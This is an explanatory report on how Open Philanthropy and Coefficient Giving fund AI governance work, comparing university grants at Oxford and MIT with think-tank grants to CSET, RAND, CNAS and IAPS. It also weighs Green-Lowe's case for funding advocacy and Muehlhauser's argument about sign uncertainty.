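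Kolt and many co-authors set out this program in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, dated January 2026 on the initiative's *Publications* page. One co-author, Nicholas Caputo, is a legal researcher at the Oxford initiative and had already published *Alignment as Jurisprudence* in a Yale law journal. The two grantees are therefore working in the same young field. The paper's subject matches the purpose of Kolt's grant, but whether the grant paid for the paper is unconfirmed. Kolt's other well-known article, *Governing AI Agents*, first appeared before the award.

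Legal alignment is appealing because societies have already argued over their laws, while a company's rules for its model reflect the views of its staff. But laws conflict across borders, leave gaps and are sometimes unjust. A system that obeyed every current law could still do great harm in a situation no legislature had foreseen. The January paper sets out an agenda, and it will be harder for the lab to show that models trained or instructed in this way behave better.

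### The time a doctorate takes

The obvious objection to training governance researchers is that it takes too long. De Zoete, arguing in March 2025 for more frequent AI summits, said that "the world could look very different in a year", and a student who began that autumn will need about four years to finish.

Supporters reply that doctoral students do useful work long before they graduate, and Oxford has good examples. Bucknall co-led *Open Problems*, advised the UK institute and spent part of his doctorate at Stanford, studying how to verify the authenticity of proprietary models. Ben Harack, another doctoral affiliate, led *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a 27-author report on how countries could check one another's compliance with AI agreements. Baker wrote most of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues,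 2025), a report on the same problem.

These examples answer the complaint about speed, but they make it harder to tell what the grant added. Baker's report came out in July 2025, before the Oxford cohort started, and a newsletter that year listed Baker as affiliated with RAND, an American policy research organization. Bucknall and O'Gara were also publishing on governance before the program existed. Oxford has clearly recruited strong people. The grant will have added something if they do better work there than they would have done elsewhere, or if it draws in students who would otherwise have stayed out of governance. It is too early to tell whether it has done either.

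Whether a four-year doctorate is too long also depends on the problem. An attack on a 2025 model may be obsolete before the student who discovered it graduates. But a doctorate is about the right length for research on AI hardware. O'Gara and colleagues point out that hardware changes take a long time to reach commercial production, so researchers have to start before a government asks for them.

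## The case for funding think tanks and advocates instead

Some critics accept that university research is useful but think the money would do more good elsewhere. Some of them favor think tanks, research organizations that write mainly for government, because they work fast, know officials and can produce drafts that a lawmaker can use. Others think AI governance already has enough research, regardless of who does it, and would give additional money to advocacy organizations, which try to get particular policies adopted. They would therefore also object to many think-tank grants.

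### The money that went to Washington

Open Philanthropy's published awards to four policy-facing organizations total about $162.6 million, five times its total for universities. Most of that went to CSET. Open Philanthropy predicted in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that demands for government action on AI would become more frequent, and argued that officials would need good advice. It had particular confidence in CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. His team included former officials from the CIA and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

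The funder warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He moved to the White House in 2021, but the funder renewed the grant that August, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Matheny later became head of RAND, where he could spend all six gifts in the table below as he chose. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, he divided the largest among several projects, including a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school and a center for China studies. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists much the same uses for the latest gift.

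The other two recipients are the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which studies AI standards, compute and international governance. Their awards include those described in Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* and *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*.

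| Recipient | Date | Amount | Term | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Jan 2019 | $55,000,000 | Five years | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | Jan 2021 | $8,000,000 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | Aug 2021 | $38,920,000 | Three years | Good Ventures |
| RAND | Apr 2023 | $5,500,000 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | Oct 2023 | $10,500,000 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | 2024 | $2,500,000 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
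| RAND | Jul 2024 | $5,000,000 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | After Jul 2024 | $6,000,000 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | Not stated | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | Jul 2022 | $5,149,398 | Three years | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | After Jul 2022 | $8,324,325 | Three years | Good Ventures |
| IAPS | Jan 2024 | $2,916,898 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| IAPS | Apr 2024 | $828,049 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
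| IAPS | Apr 2025 | $11,510,081 | Two years | Good Ventures |

The table leaves out several CNAS awards from 2017 to 2020, so the total is a minimum. Even without CSET, the other three organizations received almost twice as much as the universities. Moving the university money to think tanks would therefore have only modestly changed a portfolio already weighted toward Washington.

RAND provides the best evidence of what a think tank can do quickly. A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, citing Politico, describes RAND staff giving the White House "substantial" written drafts for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to the letter, the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. No university grant has had a comparable result. But the letter was meant as criticism, and a RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly,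 as initial recommendations for some provisions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### Green-Lowe's argument for advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a group of about ten people that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. Open Philanthropy and several other donors declined to fund it, and it stopped operating in 2025. That year Green-Lowe, who had an obvious stake in the matter, published a series of essays arguing that donors worried about AI spend far too much on research.

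He estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He went through organizations' websites and some LinkedIn profiles and sorted people by job title, counting a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. Some researchers also brief officials, but he calculated that the ratio would still be almost three to one if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as professional advocates.

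Outsiders can't easily check the count, because Green-Lowe shares his list only case by case. The count also leaves out many of the people the university grants support. He excluded professors with no explicit link to a policy or research institute, most students, and organizations outside the US, which rules out Oxford. He left out Epoch AI because it mainly predicts trends in AI, and the same reasoning would exclude much of FutureTech's work. Most of his 202.5 researchers probably work at think tanks and similar nonprofits, so the ratio is at least as much a criticism of grants to those groups as of grants to universities.

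Green-Lowe argues that governance research helps only through the people who use it. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site, where a crew of 1,000 should include one but a crew of two should not. If a study makes every advocate one percent more effective, it is worth about half an extra advocate when there are 56 of them, and would be worth ten if there were 1,000. The comparison is a little unfair to research, since a surveyor's work serves one site and a good study can serve advocates, regulators and companies for years.

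Green-Lowe also listed eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but nobody was turning into legislation and taking to lawmakers. One commenter thought a healthy field should propose far more policies than it drafts, because a few policies probably do most of the good and some turn out to be impractical or harmful. Green-Lowe agreed that some filtering is fine but complained that nobody was choosing the best proposals, drafting them and promoting them.

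He is especially critical of academic papers. In his view, donors rarely explain who is supposed to read a paper, what the reader will do differently, and why that would make a catastrophe less likely. The MIT grants are open to this criticism, since Open Philanthropy doesn't identify an intended reader in its short public descriptions of them.

Green-Lowe blames the grantmakers' backgrounds and methods. By his count, the main AI safety funders employed four people with a research background for every one with an advocacy background, and he found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. In an earlier job, he helped counties award money for homelessness services. Judges scored applications against a written rubric, which included up to eight points for providing as many apartments as promised. He argues that without a rubric, grantmakers will tend to favor the kind of work they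 know.

### How the funder chooses

The funder, Coefficient Giving, publishes six criteria: whether the project has a plausible way to reduce catastrophic risk, the applicant's track record, the applicant's judgment, awareness of what could go wrong, cost-effectiveness, and scale. But staff weigh these "holistically", without a published scoring system, so a rejected applicant can't tell how close the proposal came.

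When Open Philanthropy rejected Green-Lowe's group, it praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and found its lobbying record too weak. It also held lobbying organizations to an especially high standard because money for them is scarce. Donors get no US tax deduction for gifts to the type of nonprofit that can lobby without limit. Private foundations also face tax penalties if they earmark grants for lobbying, so a foundation couldn't simply have given the MIT money to lobbyists.

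One grantmaker defended the lack of explicit targets by pointing out that groups might game them. An organization scored on its number of congressional meetings could book hundreds of pointless ones. Green-Lowe replied that a rubric can also score the quality of the meetings, and that a donor can overrule the total score. A manager at another fund had suggested comparing projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right. A rubric wouldn't remove that difficulty, but if the funder had published even a rough one for the university grants, outsiders could now compare the results with what the funder expected.

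Now that the open call has closed and staff look for projects themselves, academics without contacts at the funder find it harder to get considered. Coefficient Giving had meant to keep the call open indefinitely. The first form was supposed to take no more than an hour, and most applicants could expect an answer within a week. Coefficient Giving favored applicants working with established institutions such as think tanks or academic labs. It says more calls are likely but has set no date.

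A professor with a good idea must therefore wait for another call or hope the funder notices the work. Previous grantees have an advantage, since the call advised them to contact the staff member who handled their last grant. The change may produce better-targeted grants, but it makes grantmaking depend more on the staff's own judgment and contacts, which Green-Lowe objects to.

### The risk of promoting a harmful policy

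In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, explained why the funder was cautious about pushing for particular policies. He warned that achieving a policy goal could make things worse. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe, for example, might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty" because the funder doesn't know whether the effect would be positive or negative.

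He gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of doing almost nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant instead has a 40 percent chance of the same benefit, a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, and a 40 percent chance of doing nothing, the expected benefit is:

$$0.4 \times 100 + 0.2 \times (-100) = 20$$

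The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but the possibility of harm has doubled the price of each unit to $50,000. Muehlhauser's team therefore put much of its effort into research on which goals were worth pursuing, and into training and advice. It supported advocacy for goals it had come to think would help.

Whether this still holds in 2026 depends partly on how much time is left to learn. On Muehlhauser's numbers, research that ruled out the harm would raise the expected benefit from 20 units to 40. But if the time spent on it cut the chance of success from 40 percent to 20 percent, the expected benefit would be 20 again. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years have good reason to worry about such delays.

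When Open Philanthropy launched CSET in 2019, it worried that regulation could be premature. Governments have since passed AI laws, so a donor that stays out of the debate leaves others, including AI companies, to shape them. Muehlhauser has since called a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He added that most concrete progress had come from people working behind the scenes for years, which is a better argument for think tanks than for public campaigns.

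The 2020 argument is still persuasive for policies whose effects are hard to predict, such as strict limits on compute. It is much weaker for modest measures such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, where the chance of harm is lower and further study would probably add little. It is also not a reason to prefer a university to a think tank, since either can do the research.

### The complaint about donor influence

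Other critics think Open Philanthropy already has too much influence over AI policy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the funder's focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules for tech companies, as Fortune (2023) also reported. RAND's part in the executive order drew similar criticism. A RAND spokesperson replied that RAND's job is to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

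The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* repeated the complaint in 2026. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who had been a faculty fellow at CSET, responded that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Congress had passed the law under which he was appointed to bring technical academics into government.

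These reports focused on government staff and think tanks, not the MIT or Oxford grants. Still, a lab that gets most of its money from one donor has an incentive to study what interests that donor, and FutureTech seems to be in that position. There is no public evidence that the funder influenced its findings.

### What remains in dispute

Green-Lowe's list of orphaned policies suggests that advocates are scarcer than ideas. But Reuel and colleagues found that governments lack the technical tools to carry out many of their existing plans, which more lobbying won't supply. Open Philanthropy's experience has been mixed. It told Green-Lowe that several advocacy groups were doing great work and there weren't enough donors for them all. For right-of-center AI policy work, however, Muehlhauser said that money was available but promising projects were hard to find. A donor could learn more by paying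 experienced lobbyists to take a few of the orphaned policies to Congress. The field would need more research if the bills stalled because nobody could answer technical questions about enforcement, and more advocates if lawmakers lost interest only when the lobbyists stopped calling.

It is also unclear whether academic standing influences officials. Muehlhauser's favorite precedent is a 1991 Harvard study on the danger that Soviet nuclear weapons would end up in the wrong hands. The president of the Carnegie foundation, which had helped pay for the study, arranged for Ash Carter and his co-authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". Carter stayed after a briefing to draft legislation with the senators' staff, and by 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. But the senators were already working on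 a similar plan, and Carter acted as an advocate as well as a scholar.

Academics seem to have had less access on AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The White House's single citation of Thompson's work is only slight evidence of influence. A university and a think tank could test the value of prestige by writing a briefing together. The university would send it to some officials and the think tank would send it to others, and they would compare how many in each group agreed to meet.

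The length of the grants is harder to judge. CSET's first award ran for five years and both CNAS awards ran for three, so long grants aren't unique to universities. Coefficient Giving usually prefers to fund new grantees for one or two years before considering a renewal, but it funded the Oxford program for four years from its launch.

Longer grants can keep a lab working through periods when governments lose interest, until officials want its advice again. Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, points to a series of international summits that changed its focus. Britain hosted the first, in late 2023, as a summit on AI safety. France called its early 2025 summit the "AI Action Summit", and US Vice President JD Vance said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The drawback of longer grants is that research plans go out of date quickly.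 Open Philanthropy recommended MIT's largest award eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. FutureTech evidently adapted, since *On the Origin* came out in the fourth year of that award and addressed a current question about AI forecasts. To find out whether this was typical, the funder could compare each lab's original proposal with what it published and who used the results.
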